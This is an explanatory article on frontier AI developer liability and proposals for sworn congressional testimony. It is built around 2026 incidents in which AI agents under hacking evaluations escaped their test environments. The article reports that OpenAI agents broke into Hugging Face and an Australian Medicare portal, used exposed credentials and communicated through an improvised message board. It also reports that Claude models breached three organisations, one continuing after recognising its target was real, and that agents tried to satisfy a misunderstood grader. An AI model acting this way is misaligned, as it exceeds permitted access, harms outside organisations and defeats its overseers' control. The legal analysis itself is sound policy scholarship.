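# Legal liability of frontier AI developers and proposals to question them under oath

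## The two proposals and the incidents behind them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. During 2026, two proposals about these companies gained support in the United States. One was that they should pay for the harm their systems cause, and the other was that their executives and staff should describe under oath what happens inside their laboratories. Much of the support for both came from an incident in July 2026. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software on their own) were taking a hacking test at OpenAI when they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

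### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs an online platform where researchers and companies store and share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a notice dated 16 July, was the first public account of the break-in. An autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of the company's production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had detected the intruder itself, shut it out and reported the matter to law enforcement, but did not know whose model the agents used.

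Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it had never meant to release. OpenAI was testing them on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym, and had reduced some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The test was internal and involved no customers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report, both released on 26 August, gave a fuller chronology. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. By 4 July the agents had overloaded and knocked out one of OpenAI's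 internal services. Security staff closed the routes they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet a day later. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. On 17 July, after learning of the Hugging Face notice, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An inquiry began only on 19 July, after an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's own network, and it traced the breach to OpenAI's agents the next day.

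Hugging Face bore most of the harm. It had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and pay outside forensic specialists. A claim for compensation would start with costs like these. OpenAI added in a 28 July update that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

### Anthropic's breaches and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left a connection open.

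In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure in how the models behave. Anthropic was judging itself, and one of its own findings fits poorly with that conclusion, because the model in the database case continued after recognising that its target was real.

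In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The agent had been looking up medical spending and found a way around the portal's blocks. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the information the agent reached consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, with no sign of access to patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

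OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the damage did. The company sent its warning to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for a day and a half. Government papers tabled in parliament in November show that OpenAI's security team had written up the breach internally about four weeks before sending that email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is based on those papers.

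| Victim | Unauthorised access | Developer identifies it | Developer tells the victim | Public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one of the three still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government |

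### Why liability and testimony are one subject

A claim for compensation over any of these events would depend on what the company knew and how it responded. Almost everything outsiders know about this comes from what the company chose to publish.

Two weeks before the intrusion, people at OpenAI had connected the suspicious activity behind the 27 June alert to the agents under test, but the run continued. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed, and failed to act on, several such signs. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' communications was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. A plaintiff would want to know who advised against stopping the run, what that person had seen, and who else heard about it, but the published record does not settle any of these questions.

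Congress had no better information. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI asking for a briefing. Their letter, posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), cites OpenAI's own announcement and press reports in its footnotes.

OpenAI's account of the incident also changed. On 21 July it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which a reader could easily take to mean that it had caught the intrusion. A few days later unnamed sources told reporters that OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat, a claim carried in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The August report confirmed this. As Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI had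 not known about the intrusion for a week. OpenAI also revised its explanation of the agents' motive. In July it described them breaking in to steal the answers to their test, but by August it had concluded that most of them already had the answers and were trying to satisfy a grading program that they had misunderstood. These changes need not imply dishonesty, since OpenAI had labelled the July findings preliminary and first accounts of security incidents are often wrong. But for five weeks the public had little other information about the incident.

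In a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and give sworn answers during a stage called discovery. But a US federal judge can dismiss a complaint that does not allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, and discovery usually comes later. A victim's case may therefore be dismissed for lack of inside information that only discovery would have revealed. Sworn testimony before Congress is one way to get such information before suing.

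A serious objection, mainly to liability, is that a company that expects to pay for whatever turns up in its records has a reason to search them less thoroughly. The companies disclosed a good deal voluntarily. OpenAI gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' actions. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins and might never have found out without its voluntary search. It is hard to say how much liability would discourage such searches in practice, but any liability rule has to account for that risk.

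### Damages after harm, and rules before it

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, such as when a careless driver hits a cyclist or a factory poisons a neighbour's well. If the claim succeeds, the court orders the wrongdoer to pay damages, which are meant to put the victim, as far as money can, in the position they would have been in had the wrong not happened. The prospect of paying damages also gives others a reason to be careful. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures made much of it.

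Tort law fits these incidents better than criminal law does, because a person can owe damages for carelessness without having meant any harm. The main federal hacking statute is aimed at people who gain access intentionally, and OpenAI described the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, examines how Australia's criminal and privacy laws might apply when an AI system gains access without human intervention.

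Liability applies after harm has occurred, while regulation lets an authority set requirements in advance, such as a safety test or a secure laboratory, and punish a company that ignores them even if nobody has yet been harmed. The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in 1984. Liability works better where the company understands the risk better than any regulator could, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. It also avoids the cost of supervising companies that never hurt anyone. Regulation works better where the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or where the company is likely to escape being sued.

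On this test, the case for holding frontier AI developers liable is mixed. Developers know more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. But the victims in Anthropic's case had not noticed the intrusions, and people don't sue over injuries they don't know about. The disasters that worry people most could also cost more than any company is worth. Liability alone therefore seems insufficient, though it could still play a large part, and most serious versions of the idea treat it as a complement to regulation.

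### Who would be the defendant

Three kinds of party may be responsible when an AI system causes harm. The developer, which European Union law calls the "provider", trains the model. The deployer puts the model into use, often inside its own product, as when a software firm builds a medical assistant on another company's model and sells it to hospitals. The user gives the system instructions. In an ordinary dispute, each can blame the others. The developer may say the deployer was reckless, the deployer may say the model was defective, and both may say the user ignored the warnings.

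The Hugging Face case is unusually clear-cut in this respect because OpenAI filled all three roles. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), signed by dozens of advocacy groups, makes this its central point. OpenAI determined the system's capabilities, designed the test, set the objectives and controlled the safeguards, and no malicious customer was involved.

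Even so, OpenAI could point to other parties. The agents got out through an unknown flaw in another company's software, they used passwords that strangers had left exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face's own systems had security flaws. Anthropic could point to Irregular, though Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

The model is the only participant that cannot be sued. A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or a body, such as a corporation, that the law treats as able to own property, make contracts and be sued. A model is software with no assets to pay damages, so a judgment against it would compensate nobody. It would also deter nothing, because the company makes the decisions that a court might want to influence, such as how to train the model, how closely to watch it and when to stop a test. After the July incident,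 OpenAI deactivated its research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. These steps may have been sensible, but they did not compensate Hugging Face.

An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer was blameless. That rule doesn't cover harm done by an AI system, because it requires an employee who is a person and who committed a wrong. For now, a claimant has to base a claim on the developer's own conduct or on the law on defective products, or persuade a legislature to pass a new law.

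### Oath, subpoena and perjury

An oath is a formal promise to tell the truth, backed by the threat of prosecution for perjury. Perjury is knowingly making a false statement under oath about a matter material to the inquiry, and federal law punishes it with up to five years in prison. A false statement in a company blog post is not perjury, although other laws, such as those against misleading investors, may apply.

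A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, with a penalty for refusing. Courts, congressional committees and some government agencies can issue one. In August, House Democrats, then in the minority, sent OpenAI 23 questions with a two-week deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*), but they had no way to compel a reply.

Perjury does not cover honest mistakes or, since the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Bronston v. United States*, answers that are literally true but misleading. OpenAI's phrase about discovering the activity internally is an example. Its staff did discover something internally, on 19 July, so a witness could probably have repeated the phrase under oath without committing perjury. A follow-up question about the date would have shown why the phrase was misleading, so the oath is most useful to a questioner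 who already knows enough to ask that question.

### The proposals and their supporters

The liability proposal would make frontier AI developers pay for harm their systems cause to others, under existing tort law or a new statute. Versions of the proposal differ on whether victims must prove carelessness and whether developers can gain legal protection by meeting safety conditions.

Support in Congress for holding AI developers liable crosses party lines but is still thin. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 that would let people sue AI developers over defective products. According to Barrientos's *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath*, which summarizes other outlets' reporting, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, are working on a framework that would set safety standards and "clarify liability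 rules". Clarifying the rules could widen or limit liability. The groups behind the Public Citizen letter asked for legally enforceable accountability but did not say whether they meant damages.

Opponents have been easier to identify when a specific bill was under consideration. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. President Donald Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back and prefers what he calls "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

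The testimony proposal would have Congress question the heads of AI companies, and the staff who know the details, in public and under oath. Its supporters also want the logs of what the systems did. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Representatives Greg Casar and Delia Ramirez led 19 House Democrats in asking Speaker Mike Johnson on 10 August for open hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and to find out what "potential negligence" lay behind the breaches. Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify* describes the demand as one for sworn testimony. Republicans have also shown interest. In September Hawley told OpenAI that his Senate subcommittee was investigating the hack, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

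Few politicians argue openly against putting executives under oath. Those who resist the idea have mostly done so by not acting on it. Johnson's office did not respond to MeriTalk's request for comment, and he has previously warned that too much regulation could stifle the market.

The November elections improved the prospects of questioning developers under oath more than those of a federal liability statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take over the power to subpoena when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Committees can issue subpoenas without Trump's approval, but a liability statute would still need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override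 his veto, and Democrats are short of two-thirds in both.

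## Negligence: proving that a developer took too little care

Until Congress passes a liability statute, people harmed by a frontier model have to sue under existing law, usually state negligence law. A company is negligent when it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. Because this rule covers almost any activity that puts other people at risk, it already applies to AI. In the 2026 law-review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

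Some scholars think that is roughly enough. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general rules of this sort handle new technologies better than new statutes do, because legislatures tend to act in alarm, guess wrong about where a technology is going, and write rules that suit the largest companies.

To succeed in negligence, a claimant has to prove four elements: that the defendant owed a duty to take care, that it breached the duty by taking too little care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind that courts compensate. The claimant must show that each element is more likely than not, and the claim fails if any one is not proved.

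### Duty, and losses that are only money

A duty of care is easy to establish when a model injures someone or damages their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people it has never dealt with.

But much of the harm that AI agents can do is financial. Courts call a loss purely economic when it does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property, and in most situations they recognise no duty to avoid causing it. Judges worry that a single accident can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. California's supreme court applied the rule in 2019 to a gas leak that drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. Local businesses lost their customers, but they could not recover in negligence because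 the leak had not damaged their premises or goods.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. A human salesman's employer would probably have to pay, but that rule does not extend to models. The developer had no duty to protect the customer from a purely financial loss, so the customer has no claim against anyone. He proposes that courts recognise a new duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

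### Breach and the Hand formula

In 1947 Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, expressed the test for carelessness as an inequality. The case concerned a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. On Hand's test, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of an accident multiplied by the loss L that the accident would cause:

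B < P × L

Suppose isolating a test network from the internet would cost a developer $2 million. Without isolation, there is a 5% chance that agents will escape and attack someone, causing $100 million of loss. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million, which is more than the $2 million cost of isolation, so leaving the network connected is negligent.

This assumes that isolation removes the whole risk. If it only cut the chance of escape from 5% to 4%, the developer would spend $2 million to save an expected $1 million, and could reasonably decline.

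Juries rarely see the formula. California's standard instruction tells them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and doesn't mention cost or probability. But the formula shows what the two sides would argue about. A company can document the cost of a precaution. Nobody has accident statistics for escaping agents, so P is a guess, and the people best placed to estimate it are the defendant's own employees. In the example above, a developer that had put the chance at 1% would have calculated an expected loss of only $1 million and, under the formula, would have had no reason to isolate the network.

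The probability also changes with what the company learns. Once OpenAI's responders had traced the 27 June alert to agents under test, the company could hardly treat an escape as a remote possibility. The burden to weigh against that risk was the burden of pausing.

### Custom, company policy and statute as evidence

Claimants usually also compare the defendant's conduct with industry practice. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather reports that had sent other tugs into shelter. Tugs did not commonly carry radios, but Hand, who also wrote this decision, held in 1932 that the owners were still at fault, because a whole industry may lag behind in adopting a useful device. *Catastrophic Liability*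 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the reasoning rested on how little a radio cost compared with the cargo.

The case matters here because only a handful of companies train frontier models, so what they commonly do is the industry's custom. Even if they all ran hacking tests on networks with a route to the internet, that custom would not excuse any of them. A company that falls below the custom is in a worse position, because courts generally treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

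Kierans and colleagues, one of whom was at Hugging Face, argue that voluntary frameworks already carry legal force through tort law. They give the example of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. "Legal force" seems too strong a term. A judge may let a jury consider such a framework, but NIST's is very general, and the jury could decide that a company that ignored it still took enough care.

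A claimant will also want to show that the developer broke its own published safety policy, but this may help less than expected. New York's highest court has held that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. If it were, companies would have a reason to set themselves low standards. A claimant can still use the policy to prove that the company had thought about the danger.

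Breach of a statute is stronger evidence of carelessness. Courts often treat it as powerful or even conclusive if the legislature passed the statute to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But a risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could argue that the legislature meant to prevent incidents much larger than the Hugging Face intrusion.

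Developers hold most of the evidence about breach, so Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule. It builds on *res ipsa loquitur*, an old doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it. If a model did something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, that alone would be enough to put the case before a jury, though the developer could still try to show that it had been careful. He adds that claimants may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many independent specialists used to work for developers and may still hold shares in them, and outside testing groups depend on developers for access to their models.

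### Causation when nobody predicted the behaviour

A claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that this requirement will defeat many claims against AI developers. Suppose a developer skips a round of safety tests and its model later gives someone dangerous advice. The victim must prove that the tests would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Nobody can trace the advice through the model's inner workings, so the link between the missing tests and the injury may be very hard to prove.

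Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat deserving claims. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a crewman who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. Nobody could say whether a search would have saved him, but the court ordered the shipowner to pay full damages. Ramakrishnan's reading of the cases is fair, but the captain's carelessness was plain, and Ramakrishnan accepts that judges are most generous about causation when the evidence of breach is strong. A claimant who could prove little about either breach or causation should expect less help.

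The harm must also have been foreseeable. It is generally enough that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, and a company that tests how well its agents hack can foresee that they might hack the wrong target. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that language models strain the foreseeability requirement because neither the developer nor the user can predict the path an agent will take, but courts do not usually require the defendant to have foreseen the path.

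Weil also objects that some dangerous behaviour may be impossible to predict or prevent with current science, and a court cannot call a developer careless if no reasonable precaution would have stopped it. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. In each case he found, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's behaviour was impossible to foresee. California's AB 316 bars a related defence by preventing anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system acted autonomously.

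### Misuse by strangers, and chains of companies

When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm. The modern trend is to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it will often fail, because the developers themselves have warned about misuse. But they note that some courts have protected gun makers even where misuse was foreseeable, partly because the judges thought liability would be bad for society. States disagree about the liability of gun makers and could disagree about that of AI developers too.

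The victim of such a crime may never learn that it involved AI, let alone whose model was used. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what its customers do. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can run a copy and the developer has no record of what they do with it. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier kind of release.

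Harm can also involve several companies, as it did with Anthropic and its testing firm, Irregular. If both firms were careless, both may owe damages. States differ on whether each firm pays only its own share or the victim can collect the full amount from either (joint and several liability). The companies can agree by contract who will bear the cost. For the victim, the main effect of having more companies involved is that there are more defendants to identify, sue and get documents from.

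### The suits brought so far

Ramakrishnan describes a first major batch of tort suits over models of this kind, most of them about what chatbots said to users. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the family of a boy who killed himself allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up a model's launch to beat Google by a day. They say this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and the model passed. Claimants filed seven more suits against the company on a single day in November 2025. Another suit, filed that December, concerns a man who killed his mother after a chatbot allegedly confirmed his delusions about her.

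None of the cases he describes has produced a verdict on what reasonable care requires. The first major one was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim in 2025, and in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it and four related cases.

Because these claims mostly concern deaths, the rule on economic loss is not an obstacle. The claimants will have more difficulty proving causation. In *Raine*, OpenAI points to the boy's existing mental illness.

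### Hugging Face as a claimant

Hugging Face would have good evidence of breach, because OpenAI published much of it. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar hypothetical case, in which a model under test writes a computer worm that escapes through a gap in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July despite the earlier warning signs. It would answer that it had first closed the escape routes it had found. A jury would have to decide whether that was enough care for agents that had already got out.

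Hugging Face could probably prove causation too. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried out the intrusion, and a longer pause in July would have prevented it. OpenAI's lawyers would point to the flaws in Hugging Face's security. In California and New York, any fault by Hugging Face would reduce its compensation in proportion, but in a few states, including Virginia, it would bar the claim completely.

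Damage would be the weak point of a negligence claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that all of Hugging Face's costs of recovering from the attack were purely economic loss. Hugging Face would reply that the agents had damaged its servers, which are property. It is unclear how a court would rule. In 2003 California's supreme court rejected a claim by Intel against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. A server that its owner has to rebuild looks more like damaged property than one that received unwanted emails. The copying of four code repositories is harder to count as property damage, because Hugging Face still had the originals.

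The new duty Ramakrishnan proposes would help, because it covers economic loss when a model behaves like a criminal. But he describes it as a duty about releasing agents, and OpenAI never released its research model, so a court would have to extend the duty to testing. That seems a natural step, since he defends negligence partly because it covers models that escape from tests.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

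The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, fits Hugging Face's losses much better than negligence law does. It lets some victims sue, and its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring systems. The obstacle is intent, because the offences closest to these facts require someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or to have knowingly sent harmful code in order to cause damage.

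OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack test machines, but according to the company, nobody intended them to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors normally prove a company's intent through its employees, and a model is not an employee. Carelessness about where the agents might go is not enough to prove intent. The Act also expressly bars civil claims for the negligent design of software.

The position would be different if an employee had known the agents were attacking an outside company and let them continue. OpenAI says it did not trace the intrusion to its agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

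### Dividing fault between user and developer

OpenAI had no customer to blame in July, but most agents work for users, so a court may have to divide the fault between the developer and the user. Yao proposes that courts do this by finding the step in the interaction log where the agent departed from its assigned task.

In one case Yao discusses, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the goal but not this method. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for methods the client did not control. The developer may therefore be liable if it set no spending limit and required no confirmation. The user would share the fault if he had knowingly let the agent sign contracts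 at its own discretion.

Yao uses another analogy, an employee on a "frolic", for an agent that replaces the user's goal with a different one. In law, an employee is on a frolic when they abandon the job to pursue a purpose of their own, and the employer does not have to pay for the resulting harm.

Both analogies explain why the user should not pay, but not why the developer should. When a contractor or an employee who strays from assigned work causes harm, that person is liable. A model can't be liable, so Yao argues that the developer should be, because it built an agent that could act this way without asking.

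Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers. Their agents should ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show their sources and uncertainty, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. If logs are missing, the court could hold that against whoever controlled them. Jurors can judge whether a company built a confirmation step more easily than whether it trained a model well or whether users read the warning before clicking.

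### How mock jurors divide the blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how ordinary people divide fault in an experiment reported in November. They recruited 199 US participants through the online platform Prolific and trained them in what counts as legal fault. Each participant judged two of four short stories. The four stories involved a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

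In the first round, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system itself. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had given identical first answers about the leaked manuscript show how differently people did this:

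| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second round, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all of the AI's share of the blame to the deployer. Participant B raised everyone else's share roughly in proportion. Participant C shifted blame to the victim and the user and reduced the deployer's share. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. On a stricter measure, which ignores proportional increases like participant B's, the figure was 26 out of 95 (27%).

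In the third round, a calculator showed participants how their percentages of fault would determine compensation. A random third saw only gradual rules. The rest saw one rule with a cliff, such as denying compensation to a victim with at least half the fault. Only 10 of 258 answers in this group crossed a cliff, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that saw only gradual rules. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the compensation, and gave the same explanation as before.

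Nguyen and colleagues conclude that companies and users that carelessly deploy or use generative AI should be jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect from the company even if jurors put most of the blame on a user with no money. They acknowledge that this would not help when the blame shifts only to the victim.

The study's main limitation on this question is that it left out frontier developers. The researchers treated the split between developer and deployer as a matter for contracts, so the results cannot show how jurors would judge a company whose model another firm had built into its product. Participants also worked alone from a single paragraph, without witnesses, lawyers or other jurors.

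Calling the shifted blame "leakage" implies that the deployer should have absorbed it, but the researchers do not fully commit to that view. They deliberately gave the deployer no part in causing the harm in two of the stories, although about three-quarters of the answers blaming the AI came from the other two. The finding about cliffs is even weaker because, for some rules, most participants' starting answers were too far from the cliff to give them much reason to cross it.

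### Whether liability discourages developers from looking

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to the other liability rules, yet he argues that liability of any kind can discourage developers from investigating their own risks. A company that studies a danger creates evidence that its model can cause harm and that the company knew this. Evidence that it knew can expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals have a similar incentive to avoid investigating, but regulators can make them test and report. He sees no comparable regime for frontier AI in the United States, where the public depends heavily on developers to discover what their models might do.

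One reply is that a careful investigation helps a company in court. Kierans and colleagues argue that good safety records reduce liability, citing research on nuclear security that drew on judges, attorneys and insurers. But nuclear operators have to keep records for their inspectors anyway, unlike a developer that can choose whether to write something down. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods reported in 2023, based on interviews with people in the field, that lawyers managing a data breach sometimes stop forensic investigators from writing a report at all, for fear that it will come out in a lawsuit.

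Ignorance is no defence, because courts consider what a company should have known as well as what it did know. But the claimant then has to prove what a proper investigation would have found, which is difficult if nobody carried one out. Ramakrishnan thinks that removing the need to prove fault would not solve the problem either. Evidence of what the company knew could still increase the damages, and holding evidence that its model had caused the harm would become even more costly.

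Anthropic voluntarily searched its test records in July despite the threat of lawsuits, which is some evidence against his argument. But OpenAI's announcement had just made such a search hard to avoid, and the damage it uncovered was small. A developer that suspected it would find something ruinous would have much more to lose by looking.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could change the incentive. A developer that loses a case could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm or disclose it, or if it had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not hiring such investigators. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision, though in 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that such regulation might be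 premature. His doubts about extra damages seem justified, since a court could award them only after a victim had discovered the harm, sued and won. A developer that expected its failures to stay hidden would have little reason to fear the extra damages.

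## Product liability: treating a model as a defective product

In a product liability suit, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The claimant does not formally have to prove carelessness, so the argument is more about the product than about what the company's employees knew. American courts developed these rules for cars, drugs and power tools. They have not settled whether the rules also cover software that writes text, and many of the suits over chatbot deaths depend partly on the answer.

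### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from the maker's design, such as a hairline crack in a soda bottle. A design defect makes every unit too dangerous, even when built as the maker intended. A warning defect is a lack of instructions or warnings that would have made the product reasonably safe.

Manufacturing defects should be rare in AI because every copy of a model is identical. One possible example is a server on which an engineer accidentally left a safety filter off. A claimant could also argue that a model that encourages suicide departs from its intended design, since no developer wants that. If this argument succeeded, the claimant would not have to show that a better design existed. But all copies of the model would share the fault, and courts usually treat a shared fault as a design defect.

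The chatbot suits therefore focus on design and warnings. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* pleads each twice, once as strict product liability, which applies even if the company took care, and once as negligence.

### Testing a safeguard that weakens in long conversations

Courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. Under the consumer-expectation test, it is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect in foreseeable use. States differ on which test they apply, and California lets a claimant use either.

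On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post on safeguards it hoped to improve. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. The chatbot might recommend a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give a dangerous answer many messages later.

An example with invented numbers shows how the risk-utility test might apply. Suppose suicidal users have 100,000 long conversations with a chatbot each year, and it gives a dangerous reply in 10% of them. The developer could add a filter, a separate program that reads only the last few messages, so the length of the conversation doesn't affect it. When the filter detects danger, it stops the chat and displays a crisis line. This would reduce the failure rate to 1%, preventing 9,000 dangerous conversations a year. If one in 1,000 of those would have ended in a death,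 the filter would save nine lives a year. If the filter costs $9 million a year, that is $1 million per life saved, while US transport regulators value preventing a death at more than $13 million. On these figures, the design without the filter is defective.

A developer would reply that, besides costing money, the filter would interrupt nurses, novelists and grieving relatives, and that cutting off a suicidal person mid-conversation might also do harm. On feasibility, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the Raines' complaint alleges OpenAI already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. That would show that OpenAI could build a filter, but recognising a request for song lyrics is easier than recognising that someone is in danger.

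This comparison of costs and risks closely resembles the Hand formula for negligence, and many scholars think that strict liability for design is effectively negligence. But in California, since a 1978 state supreme court decision, a claimant who uses the risk-utility test need only show that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden of proof this way helps claimants when the maker holds nearly all the evidence.

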